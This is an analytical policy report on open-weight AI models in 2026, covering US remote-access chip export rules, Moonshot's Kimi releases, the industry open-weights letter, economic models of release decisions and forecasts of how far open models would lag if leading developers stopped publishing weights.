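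Under the rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of applications. Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future chip supplies. Recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media, are exempt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company and the seller meets reporting requirements.

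Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. To get a chip's figure, regulators multiply its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the limit is:

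12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 H100 chips

DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours for the final training of V3, on a version of the H100 made for China. With 758 chips, this training would take about five months. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion weights per token, compared with V3's 37 billion, so training it on the same amount of text would take roughly 14 months, and Moonshot probably used more text. A developer could therefore still train a small open-weight model below the threshold, but training a flagship model would take too long.

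The threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, including sites joined into one system by digital links. Developers couldn't avoid it by renting 700 chips from each of ten data centres, because chips have to exchange data constantly during a normal training run. Serving a finished model is easier to divide, because one site can answer a customer in Berlin without contacting the site that answers a customer in Lagos. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training much more than API sales.

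The rule also does little to stop other companies from hosting Chinese models. When DigitalOcean runs K3 for its customers, it supplies computing to them, not to Moonshot. However, the rule covers computing supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, and a cautious lawyer might ask whether a host that shares its revenue with Moonshot is running the model partly for Moonshot. The drafters probably didn't intend that reading. If they confirm this, the rule gives Moonshot another reason to publish weights, since foreign hosts will be able to use chips that Moonshot can't rent.

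### How much the rule could slow Moonshot

Faisal (2026) notes in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* that Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. People familiar with the company told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Faisal reports that its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027.

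If no other developer releases a better open-weight model in the meantime, the lag grows by a day every day between releases. On average:

average lag = lag at release + interval between releases ÷ 2

K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out. If each new model started that close, the average lag would be about five months with releases six months apart, and about eight months with releases a year apart. Starting that close would be harder with fewer chips. However, Moonshot also publishes smaller updates, which would reduce the average lag. K3.1 Pro, for example, came out less than four months after K3.

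The forecast depends on Moonshot losing all its overseas computing, but the government may grant some licences. Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping, on the day Commerce issued the rule. He suggested that Commerce might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, officials may hold back again when they review licences. The people who spoke about Moonshot were also anonymous, and a Chinese developer has some interest in making American controls sound harmful or futile.

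Z.ai's delay does not yet show that the rule works, because GLM-5.5 was already running late when the rule took effect. The new restrictions could still push its release from the end of 2026 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Four days after the rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-weight model, and said that a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion weights. If independent tests confirm this, Chinese developers can make up for part of the lost computing.

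Chinese developers can also look for chips in China. Huawei's production is limited, but in January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also covers equivalent and weaker chips. So American policy allows some older chips into China while making it harder for Chinese developers to rent newer ones abroad. Nvidia's latest forecast assumes no data-centre computing sales to China, which suggests the concession has had little practical effect so far.

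Congress may go further. Tang reports that the House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would give the November rule a firmer basis, because a law is harder for a later administration to undo than a rule. Senators have proposed letting Congress review chip licences, tracking chips after sale and forcing allies to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

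### The industry letter

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said the government should support open models but leave developers to decide whether to release them. After K3, many companies feared the administration would change its mind. On July 24, 2026, four days after the reports of a ban, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on Nvidia's site. They asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and pay for shared datasets and tests. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised the letter.

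Most of the first signatories stood to gain from open weights:

- Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware that runs them.
- Microsoft rents out computers, and Hugging Face distributes models.
- Meta, Mistral, Reflection and Arcee AI publish models.
- Perplexity, Replit and Box build products on models and want them cheap.
- Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that do the same.

None of the 25 companies that signed the open-weights letter depended on selling access to closed frontier models as much as OpenAI or Anthropic did. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* says that none of them sells such access at all, but Meta had just opened a paid API for Muse Spark 1.1, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned Washington about strong Chinese open models.

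By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX among them, but not Anthropic. The letter probably commits its signatories to little, since nearly the whole industry could sign it. It does not mention China, Moonshot or DeepSeek, so Reflection could sign it and still welcome a ban on the Chinese models that outperform its own. Hosting companies such as Together and Fireworks also signed, but they earn money from those models and would lose from a ban.

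The signatories' position on distillation was close to Kratsios's. He had called legitimate distillation fair and covert theft unacceptable. They defended distillation as a normal technique but accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" deserved a targeted legal response. Neither says exactly what makes distillation illegitimate. A rule against breaking an API's terms of service would apply to Moonshot, if Kratsios is right, but might also apply to American start-ups that train on a competitor's outputs.

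### Reviewing weights that nobody can recall

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top American models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes what followed as licensing in practice. As of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). So it is unclear whether the framework has separate rules for open weights, or whether Meta and Amazon submitted Muse Spark Open and Ergo.

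Chow reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 after officials had reportedly found ways around its safeguards. The order worked only because Anthropic had not released the model's weights. With an open-weight model, the government's only real chance to step in is to review it before release.

An open-weight model would also be nearly certain to fail a standard based on safeguards, because anyone who has the weights can train its refusals away. If officials demand safeguards that outsiders can't bypass, they are in effect capping the capability of American open models. Those models may already be close to the cap. By Raschka's dates, closed models first matched Ergo's overall score on June 9, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. Amazon still published Ergo on December 1, so officials either weren't applying such a standard or didn't consider Ergo dangerous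 enough. Overall scores are a poor guide to hacking ability, which was what worried officials about Fable.

A 30-day review need not delay a release by 30 days, because Meta and Mistral have both waited weeks between announcing a model and publishing its weights, long enough for most of a review. Uncertainty about the test is a bigger deterrent than delay. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a model it plans to give away might release a weaker one instead, or keep it closed, if it can't learn in advance what the test will be. Chinese developers face no American review, so a strict test would reduce American open releases without limiting what people can download from China.

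In November, however, the chip rule formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had created an export-control category for model weights. The government had never enforced that rule, so developers gained little in practice, and Commerce had already shown in June that it could use other export powers against a model.

### Whether restriction would work

Supporters of restriction can point to real dangers. Models such as GLM-5.3 make hacking cheaper, and the industry letter concedes that modified copies of open weights are hard to trace or reverse. Distillation lets competitors get some of the results of expensive training without paying for it, which weakens the case for investing in that training. Americans may also come to depend on Chinese technology. USCC describes a feedback loop in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which lead to wider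 use. It counted more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face that others had derived from Qwen. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI* estimates that Chinese models offer about 90% of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost, so price alone could keep that loop going.

But these arguments support different policies. A ban on use in the United States wouldn't stop a criminal abroad from downloading GLM-5.3, and it would do little to prevent distillation, since Moonshot sells Kimi in many countries. A ban would help against hidden flaws or backdoors in models that American banks and power companies run, but officials could address that risk by restricting the models only in critical systems. Limits on computing power make more sense for slowing dangerous capabilities, because they affect models that don't exist yet.

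The strongest argument for open models is that they make users less dependent on the supplier. An American company that has downloaded Kimi can keep using it whatever happens in Beijing, and can switch if someone publishes a better model. Fable 5's customers had no such protection in June. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, accepts targeted controls on frontier capabilities but warns that broader ones would push developers abroad towards Chinese models and hardware. The letter's signatories add that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. That argument is good when defenders can repair systems faster than attackers can exploit them, but weak for flaws that take months to fix.

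The effect of banning Chinese models therefore depends largely on whether American companies would replace them. On December 3, Ergo was 84 days behind K3.1 Pro, and Meta was keeping its better models closed. If the US government had banned Chinese models that day, Americans who obeyed would have lost nearly three months of progress, while everyone else could have kept downloading Kimi.

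## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares nine developers as of early December 2026. The last column is a judgement about which event would most likely make each developer more open or more closed.

| Developer | Main income | Best model opened | Best model withheld | Licence of the opened model | Event most likely to change policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | advertising | Muse Spark Open | Muse Wonder | revenue threshold, limits on use | falling far behind the closed leaders again |
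| OpenAI | subscriptions, API | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-6 models | Apache 2.0 | losing sales of its cheap models to free ones |
| Nvidia | chips | Nemotron 3 Ultra | none known | OpenMDW | big customers moving to their own chips |
| Alibaba | e-commerce, cloud | Qwen3.8-Max (text only) | Qwen4-Max | revenue threshold | a rival's open flagship winning over programmers |
| DeepSeek | API | V4.1-Flash | none known | MIT | a stock-market listing |
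| Moonshot | API | Kimi K3.1 Pro | none known | revenue threshold (K3's terms) | having enough chips for all its customers |
| Z.ai | API | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5-Turbo | security review of the largest companies | slower API growth |
| MiniMax | apps, API | M3 | none known | revenue threshold | slower growth |
| Mistral | models and computing for businesses | Large 4 | none known | permission needed to host | a model clearly better than the free ones |

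Lost API revenue does not decide which developers keep their best models closed. Most of the companies that earn their money from selling models release their best ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Mistral all do, and the one model Z.ai withheld is older than GLM-5.3. Meta and Alibaba earn most of their money elsewhere, yet each keeps a flagship closed. Only OpenAI both depends on selling models and keeps its best ones closed.

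### Opening when behind, closing after catching up

The essay *Open Weight Durability* (2026) gives this explanation. Its author doubts that a Chinese developer would release the weights of a model that beat Claude and GPT, and thinks Meta promoted openness when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead. The author doesn't accuse anyone of hypocrisy, and expects sincere supporters of openness to stop publishing too once keeping weights closed pays better.

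No Chinese language model has led the closed frontier for long enough to test this, but Chinese video models come close. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* points out that ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 compete with the best in the world and are both closed. Alibaba also stopped publishing its newer video models. These companies answer to the same government as DeepSeek and Moonshot, so Chinese policy can't explain the difference between video and language models, which probably comes from Chinese companies' stronger position in video.

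Meta and OpenAI both fit the explanation that developers publish weights when a model is behind the best closed ones. OpenAI published only a model that it had already surpassed. But nearly every company that publishes weights is behind the closed leaders, so being behind can't explain why some companies publish and others don't. Baidu kept ERNIE 5.0 closed even though it wasn't ahead of any important competitor. Moonshot fits least well, because it published K3.1 Pro even though the tests in use at launch had placed the model near the top.

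If the explanation is right, Moonshot will withhold, or at least delay, the weights of the first Kimi model that beats every closed model, and Meta will release the weights of Muse Wonder only after replacing it with a better model.

### Selling a complement

Nvidia and Amazon both publish free models and earn money from the computing such models need. *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, contrasts Nvidia's approach with Meta's. Nvidia helps other companies build their own models, while Meta publishes finished ones, which makes tokens cheap and hurts OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta has become a weaker example of this approach, though. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes its first paid API as a move to become the low-cost seller of closed models.

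Alibaba usually withholds the large models that customers most need a cloud to run, so protecting its cloud business doesn't explain its releases well. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large chip or cloud business to protect.

The wish to sell complements such as chips explains why developers keep releasing open models better than it explains when they release them, because a chip maker's motive doesn't disappear when its model gets good. But its releases can still depend on one person. When Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) called it a major setback for American open models, although Nvidia's financial interest in them hadn't changed. Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate him on November 23, eleven days after he resigned (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*).

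If this explanation is right, we should expect Nvidia and Amazon to keep publishing open models for as long as such models run mainly on their chips. We should also expect robot makers to start, since they sell hardware too. *Open Weight Durability* urges them to, partly because its author doesn't want a home robot that needs the internet. If robot makers keep their good models closed, the explanation will have failed in a case where it should easily hold.

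### A shortage of chips or customers

These two shortages lead to different licences. A company without customers wants as many people as possible to try its model, so it should publish on permissive terms. A company with more customers than its chips can serve wants other companies to serve the rest and pay it for the right to do so. Moonshot went from the first position to the second, and its licence changed accordingly. Reflection has hardly any customers, so it fits the first.

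The chip shortage explains less of these release decisions than it seems to. Z.ai gave away computing during its anonymous test of GLM-5.3-Flash, which a company desperate for capacity wouldn't do. TMTPost reports that all of the test's traffic ran on Chinese chips. Alibaba closed its flagship model in the same month that it lowered its forecast for cloud growth because of uncertain chip supply. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, the only customers it lacked were those with private data.

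Winning users this way also brought in little money. By mid-2026 Chinese models handled more than 60% of the tokens on OpenRouter, but according to TMTPost the developers' income hadn't kept pace, because whoever runs a model collects the payment. That helps explain why so many licences changed between June and October. Newcomers will probably publish permissively, then tighten their terms once hosting companies start to earn well from their models. Moonshot will probably keep publishing while export controls keep it short of chips.

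### A rival's model is already free

A closed model is worth less when a free one does nearly the same work. In August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash scored one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on Artificial Analysis' index and cost 60% less per task, even after OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80%. Luna therefore cost 2.5 times as much as the DeepSeek model, and had cost 12.5 times as much before the cut if the cut lowered the cost of every task equally. Customers respond to such gaps. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that the split between open and closed models on one marketplace changes with their relative price and capability.

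Mistral and Z.ai, which reopened their flagships in 2025, fit this explanation best. Baidu fits too, and so does Alibaba's release of Qwen3.8-Max soon after Kimi K3. But OpenAI responded to cheap rivals by lowering its price, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen4-Max, which it kept closed. A free rival makes a closed model less profitable but doesn't force its developer to open it. This explanation also can't account for why the first company in a field publishes its weights, since there is no free rival yet.

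The prediction applies whether a developer keeps giving away a good model or stops. While the developer gives it away, others have little to lose by publishing theirs. If the developer stops, whoever has the next-best model has a reason to sell it, because customers can no longer get one as good for free.

Being behind and facing free rivals together explain most of the cases in the table. A developer withholds a model when it is clearly better than what customers can download and the developer has a way to sell it. Moonshot does not fit this pattern. It is well ahead of the other open-weight developers but still publishes, probably because it is short of chips and has found a way to charge hosting companies. The level of the open frontier therefore currently depends on Moonshot, the company that fits the pattern least.

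### What the economic models add

Economists have started to model this choice formally. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* starts from the observation that, all else equal, a closed model earns more from its API in the short run. Developers that choose different degrees of openness must therefore have different beliefs about costs and returns.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study a developer that chooses a point between closed and open, and a specialist firm that then improves the model. A more open model is cheaper for the specialist to improve, and it moves the hosting bill from the developer to the specialist. In return the developer gives up its share of revenue and receives only a reputational reward. Without regulation, and with a fixed split of revenue, the developer's payoffs at the two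 ends are:

fully open = ε × (α + (1 − c) ÷ 2) − α

almost fully closed = (δ − c) × α

Here α is the model's starting performance, ε the reputational reward, δ the developer's share of revenue from a closed model and c the cost of hosting. If ε and δ are both 0.5 and c is 0.1, the developer gains more from opening the model when α is below 0.25 and more from closing it when α is above 0.25. Qiu and colleagues solve the full game and also find that better starting performance generally pushes the developer towards closing, even when the reputational reward is high.

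That result depends partly on the paper's assumption that the cost of preparing an open release, including managing its safety risks, rises with performance. This cost is the "− α" at the end of the first formula. Without it, an open release would be the better choice at every level of performance in this example, since 0.5 is more than 0.5 − 0.1. The owner of a strong model would then keep it closed only if the owner's revenue share, after hosting costs, exceeded the reputational reward. The formulas also include no competing developer, so they don't account for free rivals.

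Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, do include one. A developer sets a high or low fee and a level of openness. A customer, such as a company that makes a coding assistant, adapts the model and gets better at working with it. In the second period a rival offers an equally capable model at the low fee. Openness helps the customer adapt the first model, but public tools and documentation also make it easier to move to the rival. The customer stays if:

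k × use in the first period ≥ openness in the first period

The factor k measures how much the customer's experience with one model lowers the cost of continuing with it. Putting the values from one of the paper's worked figures into its formulas gives three strategies:

| k | Strategy | Fee | Openness, as a share of the maximum | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.19 | Harvest | high | 100% | leaves |
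| 0.19 to 0.24 | Defend | high | 21%, rising to 28% | stays |
| 0.24 to 0.27 | Dominate | low | 76%, rising towards 100% | stays |

When experience matters little, keeping the customer would cost the developer too much, so it opens the model fully and earns what it can now. When experience matters somewhat more, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile, and the developer makes the model much less open. When experience matters a lot, a low fee gets the customer so used to the model that the developer can be fairly open again and still keep the customer. Xu and colleagues also find that a law requiring full openness can backfire, because the developer may give up on keeping the customer and raise its fee, which can leave the customer doing less with the model than before.

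*Open Weight Durability* and Xu and colleagues draw opposite conclusions from easy switching. *Open Weight Durability* argues that developers used to gain from the tools outsiders built for open models, and gain less now that most models work with the same tools. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, the developer responds to easy switching by opening fully. The conclusions differ because Xu and colleagues assume that nobody else hosts the fully open model, so its developer can charge the high fee. Developers have roughly that advantage when the licence makes hosts pay, but not under an MIT licence, unless they can run the model much more cheaply than anyone else, as DeepSeek seems to. Xu and colleagues also assume that competing models are equally capable, so their analysis can't test whether companies close their models when they get ahead.

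### Will some challenger always publish?

Some commentators consider the supply of open-weight models resilient because developers have different motives for releasing them. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* counted six major developers in three countries, and wrote after Meta launched a closed model in April 2026 that "no single company’s participation was load-bearing". 李 (2026), in *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？* ("Why open weights are the engine of AI innovation"), draws on an InfoWorld article to argue similarly that Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Nvidia publish for different reasons, so the others still benefit from publishing if one stops. A challenger that becomes a leader may close its models, but this gives the next challenger an opening. 李 concludes that customers should rely on the overall supply rather than on any one supplier.

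The other side thinks this pattern is temporary. *Open Weight Durability* attributes open releases to four current conditions: overinvestment in AI, the lead of OpenAI and Anthropic, the prestige of publishing, and lax regulation. It says open models almost certainly don't pay for themselves at any company that releases them. Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* predicts that more companies will publish small, useful models and fewer will publish models near the frontier. It argues that giving models away will become harder to justify as training costs rise from millions of dollars to billions, and that investors will put pressure on Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai first. It proposes a consortium in which each company pays perhaps a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost of a frontier model.

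The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. A company first decides whether to train a model, which makes sense only if either publishing it or selling it closed would cover the cost. Once it has the model, it publishes it if that is worth more than selling it closed. The argument about challengers concerns the decision to publish, while rising costs affect the decision to train. A challenger that wants to publish a frontier model contributes nothing if it can't afford to train one, which is how 01.AI left the field.

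Meta's April closure was also a weak test of resilience, since Meta had no leading open model to take away. AI Central's claim was reasonable when several developers were within a few points of each other. It is no longer true at the top, where the level of open-weight AI clearly depends on Moonshot's participation.

Predictions that open releases would end have also done badly so far. ChinaTalk announced in spring 2026 that Chinese AI was going closed, after Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Z.ai launched GLM-5-Turbo without releasing the weights. It argued that the companies had to make money and that the government hadn't paid for openness. By the end of August, both companies had released the weights of new flagship models. Funding has also been easier to raise than the pessimists expected. TMTPost reports that Moonshot raised more than $3.5 billion in July alone, and DeepSeek raised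 more than that.

But investors' money isn't income from open models, and investors will want a return. DeepSeek raised its list prices for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on August 16, which Mozilla calls the first such increase for an open model. The increase shows that even the developer with the most permissive terms can't keep lowering every price, though it doesn't make DeepSeek's weights less open.

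Both sides could agree that knowing how much hosts pay under the new revenue-sharing licences would settle much of the dispute. *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* describes these licences as experiments in paying for near-frontier open models, and says a lot depends on them. 李 sees them as a sign of a maturing market, like the licence changes that the database makers MongoDB and Elasticsearch made when cloud companies sold their free software. If hosts pay enough to cover a large part of the cost of training a flagship model, openness will no longer depend on generous investors, but no developer has yet published figures that show whether they do.

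### Exits that could coincide

The resilience argument holds only if the motives are independent as well as different. Suppose five Chinese developers each have a 20% chance of stopping open releases in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five stop is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Now suppose half of that 20% comes from a single event that would stop them all, such as a government order. Each developer's risk is still 20%, but the chance that all five stop rises to about 10%, more than 300 times as high.

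A government order is the clearest common cause. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, three analysts discuss scenarios ranging from letting releases continue ("Let It Rip") to full nationalisation. The October draft is much closer to letting releases continue, but officials could withdraw its automatic licence for every large model at once. Differences in their business models would not protect Moonshot or DeepSeek.

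All of them also face the chip shortage. It delays everyone's next flagship, which lowers the open frontier even if nobody changes policy, but it also gives developers a reason to publish. The shortage is therefore more likely to delay Chinese open models than to make them closed. Tighter defences against distillation would have a similar effect on any developer that relies on the outputs of American models.

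Investors are a more serious risk. ChinaTalk estimates that Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai), compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. MiniMax and Zhipu are already listed, and Moonshot and DeepSeek may follow, so a fall in AI shares would hit all four within weeks. Several of them also share investors. Tencent has invested in DeepSeek and Zhipu, and Alibaba in Zhipu and MiniMax.

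Accounts differ on the Chinese state's financial role. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* says it is easy to see industrial policy behind China's open developers and compares it to earlier strategic subsidies. ChinaTalk says the state has spent hundreds of billions on chip hardware but has barely begun to support the developers themselves. A state fund supplied less than 2% of the money in DeepSeek's first funding round, which supports ChinaTalk's account. If ChinaTalk is right, the government can stop open releases but isn't spending enough to sustain them in a downturn.

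The Chinese government doesn't control developers outside China, but some common causes still affect them. Mistral and Reflection depend on investors' enthusiasm for AI, and Nvidia's profits depend on customers who are spending those investors' money. Developers have also changed their release policies in clusters. Mistral, Zhipu and Baichuan all closed their flagship models in early 2024. Alibaba, Z.ai and Meta all launched closed models in spring 2026, and by August all three were publishing large models again or promising to. Developers watch the same market and each other, so when one stops publishing, others become more likely to stop. Watching each other has also brought them back fairly quickly so far, because each time at least one strong developer kept publishing.

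## If the leading developers stopped releasing weights

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025 and didn't release those of another large model until Muse Spark Open in October 2026. That eighteen-month gap is the closest thing to a natural experiment on what happens to the open frontier when a major developer stops releasing weights.

### Eighteen months without a large Meta model

Meta had already lost the lead when it stopped releasing weights. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on about 110 results from 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, three months before Llama 4. Alibaba released Qwen3 in the same month as Llama 4. Lambert's timeline then lists releases by MiniMax in June, Moonshot and Zhipu in July, and OpenAI in August. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that developers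 released open-weight models faster in the third quarter of 2025 than ever before.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives dated scores for the open models that took over and for the best closed model on sale at the time.

| Date | Open-weight model | Score | Best closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 142.2 | o3, 147.3 | 5.1 |
| July 25, 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 145.8 | Grok 4, 147.4 | 1.6 |
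| December 1, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 | 7.0 |
| January 27, 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | 6.0 |
| April 20, 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 6.1 |

The lag of open models grew in late 2025 and then partly recovered. OpenAI's o3 had passed Qwen3's score 100 days before Alibaba released Qwen3. The best open score then rose by less than a point in four months, so o3 had passed V3.2's score 229 days before V3.2 came out. The lag shrank to 173 days with Kimi K2.5 and 153 with K2.6. Epoch AI's averages for the lag rose by only a month. Its margin of error for Qwen3's score runs from 142 to 153, so V3.2 may not have been any better than Qwen3.

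Meta caused little of this, because for most of the period it had no good model to withhold. On April 8, 2026, it launched a strong model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights. Muse Spark scored 155.1, about 7 points above Kimi K2.5 and 3.5 above K2.6, which Moonshot released twelve days later. Gemini 3 Pro had passed K2.6's score in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed Muse Spark's score 79 days after that. By these scores, Meta's decision set the open frontier back by about two and a half months, and the setback lasted until Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July. The margins of error overlap here too, but this is a better estimate of the effect of Meta not releasing weights than the near-zero loss of 2025.

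Other developers filled the gap Meta left in 2025 because Meta's troubles didn't affect them. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu had their own money, staff and reasons to publish, and could learn from each other's reports. But an order from Beijing or a collapse in AI investment could stop the leader and its potential replacements from releasing weights at the same time. The top three developers were also nearly level in April 2026, and the field has become less even since.

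### Counting the loss

If Moonshot stopped publishing tomorrow, people could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro or use the copies they have. The open frontier would stay at K3.1 Pro's 337 points on the Progress Index, a level that closed models had reached 93 days before December 3, by Raschka's count. If nobody published anything better:

lag = 93 days + days since December 3, 2026

The lag would grow by a month each month and reach 458 days (15 months) in December 2027. If closed models kept gaining about a quarter of a point a day, their lead would grow from 31 points to about 124.

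Other developers would probably publish something, though. In that case:

average lag = lag at release + half the time between releases + (1 − p) × time since the exit

Here p is the replacements' rate of progress as a share of the closed frontier's. Their lag behind the frontier stays constant if p is 1 and grows by half a month every month if p is 0.5.

| What happens | Lead lost, in December 2026 points | Average lag in December 2027 |
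|---|---|---|
| Releases continue as now | 0 | about 4 months |
| Moonshot alone stops | 14 | about 6 months |
| All developers open flagships a generation late | 14, until the weights arrive | 6 to 7 months |
| Revenue-threshold licences become the norm | 0 | about 4 months |
| Beijing refuses licences for the largest models | 14 | 6 to 9 months |
| All leading Chinese developers stop | 14 | 7 to 13 months |
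| Nobody publishes anything better | all later progress | 15 months |

The first row assumes that Moonshot keeps releasing models every 100 days, the time between the release of K3's weights and K3.1 Pro's, and that each is 64 days behind the closed frontier at release, as K3.1 Pro was. That gives 64 + 50 = 114 days. The estimate for the replacements starts from Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind when Amazon released it on December 1.

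### Moonshot alone stops

Moonshot might stop releasing weights once it has enough chips to serve all its customers, or once a Kimi model beats every closed one. K3.1 Pro leads Ergo by 14 points (337 − 323), a gain that takes closed models 84 days. If rivals keep releasing models 175 days behind closed ones, one of them should match K3.1 Pro around February 23, 2027. The lag would grow until then and afterwards stay at about six months (175 + 15 = 190 days), assuming some rival releases a better model about every month.

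The likely replacements are Ergo's successor, Tencent's Hy4 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Pro, if DeepSeek publishes it. Users might lose nothing for some work. For example, Artificial Analysis found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the best open-weight model on FrontierCode 2.0, with 28%. The benchmark grades changes to real software projects by whether a maintainer would accept them.

The American chip rule could also make the loss smaller. If the rule slowed Moonshot's releases to one a year, its models would average about eight months behind even if Moonshot published every one. Rivals 190 days behind would therefore lead for much of the year whether or not Moonshot kept releasing weights.

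### Flagships a generation late

Under this policy, a developer releases the weights of each flagship model only when it has a better one to sell, much as Meta did in October. The most likely reason for a developer to adopt this policy is pressure from investors who want more API revenue, especially at Moonshot and DeepSeek if they go public.

Weights released late can be worth little. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3. If it had withheld K3's weights until then, they would have trailed the closed frontier by 183 days at release instead of 95. K3.1 Pro would still be closed, and the best downloadable model in December would come from another company, since Ergo scores higher than K3.

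A late release raises the open frontier only if the delay is shorter than the developer's lead over its open rivals. K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind the closed frontier at launch, compared with 175 for Ergo, a lead of 123 days. A 99-day delay would use up four fifths of that lead. As long as others publish promptly, Moonshot would raise the open frontier only slightly more by releasing its weights a generation late than by not releasing them at all.

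If every developer delayed, Moonshot's old models could lead again, an average of 201 days behind (52 + 99 + 50). Companies with no flagship to protect, such as Reflection, or with chips to sell, such as Nvidia, would then have an easy way to take first place.

### Revenue-threshold licences become the norm

This change is already under way, and it would spread faster if Moonshot showed that hosting companies will pay a fee. Anyone could still download the best model, so the open frontier wouldn't fall, but fewer companies could sell access to that model cheaply. For example, a host that pays 30% of its gross revenue must charge 43% more to break even than one that pays no fee.

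Hosts that refuse Moonshot's terms would fall back on models with permissive licences. In Artificial Analysis' October results, the best MIT-licensed model, V4.1 Flash, scored 32, compared with 46 for K3.1 Pro. The gap was larger on scientific research tasks, where V4.1 Flash scored 13% and K3.1 Pro 34%. But cheaper models limit what Moonshot can charge. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of an average task at $0.94 for Kimi K3, $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

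These licences might even reduce the lag, if the fees pay for training that investors would otherwise have to fund. Hosts are at risk if DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi adopt them too, because a large host that wanted to avoid fees would then have to use much weaker models or keep selling old ones.

### Beijing refuses licences for the largest models

The Chinese ministries could drop the automatic licence from their final export list, or withdraw it later, for instance after someone uses a Chinese model in a serious attack. The Straits Times warned that the loss of Chinese open models could hurt start-ups and research institutions around the world more than it would hurt China's own AI industry.

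An outright refusal would stop Moonshot's next flagship and some of its likely replacements, such as Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion weights. It wouldn't stop V4.1 Flash, which has only 552 billion weights and ranks below at least ten other models if officials count each closed model separately. The ranking limit would also rise as closed models improve, so the government would be delaying the best Chinese models more than permanently capping them.

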